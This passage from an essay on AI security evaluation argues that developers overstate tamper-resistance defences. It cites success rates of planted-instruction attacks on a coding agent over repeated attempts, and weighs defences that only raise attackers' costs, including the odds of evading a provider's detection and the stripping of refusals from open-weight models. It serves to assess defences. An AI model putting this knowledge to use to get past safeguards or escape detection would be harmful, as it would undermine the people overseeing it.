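Attacks chosen by outsiders matter because developers' own tests have overstated how well their defences work. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on tamper resistance often report defences that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood several hundred steps.

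A single capability test can also mislead. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, when an attack lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by at least a tenth, its scores on tests of conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions usually fell as much, but in 11% to 21% of cases, depending on the test, they did not. An attacker who only needs a model to write code may therefore still find it useful after its knowledge score has dropped.

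For prompt attacks, the budget is the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, tested as a coding agent against planted instructions. Attackers who adapted to the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The developer has to measure the rates for larger budgets because they can't be reliably predicted from the rate for one attempt.

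### The case for defences that only raise costs

Defenders can reply that this standard is too strict. Few security measures come with a guarantee, and a lock is useful even if a skilled burglar can open it. Narisetty and colleagues insist that defences inside the model provide no guarantee, but still consider them worthwhile as one layer among several.

The reply is strongest for hosted models, where each attempt gives the provider a chance to notice the attacker. If the provider detects 2% of attempts, an attacker who needs a hundred attempts has only a 13% chance of escaping notice, compared with 98% for one who needs a single attempt. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point about hacking. They estimated that their fine-tuned model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many tries may be practical for someone searching open-source code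 for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder who has to stay hidden on a live system.

When a model's weights are published, nobody sees the failed attempts, so the benefit depends on how many attackers give up. Suppose 1,000 people would each pay $1 for an unrestricted version of the model in the table, but only 100 of them would pay $100. The defence then stops 900 people, unless one of the other 100 shares the result or another open model would meet their needs.

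To support the reply, a developer would need evidence that the cost rises under the best attacks that outside teams can find. All 72 fine-tuning runs in *A Few Steps Further* left a defended model more harmful than at release, so this evidence has to cover attacks that run well beyond the first few hundred steps. The developer would also need to know what real attackers are willing to spend and what else they could use.

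Some of this evidence becomes available only after release. A developer could record how soon an altered version without refusals appears on model-sharing sites, how much work its makers say it took, and how many people download it. It could compare these figures with those for an undefended model of similar ability and popularity. If both lost their refusals within the same week, the defence did little to delay determined attackers. It might still have kept ordinary customers from accidentally weakening the refusals. The developer could check this by testing versions those customers fine-tuned for harmless purposes.
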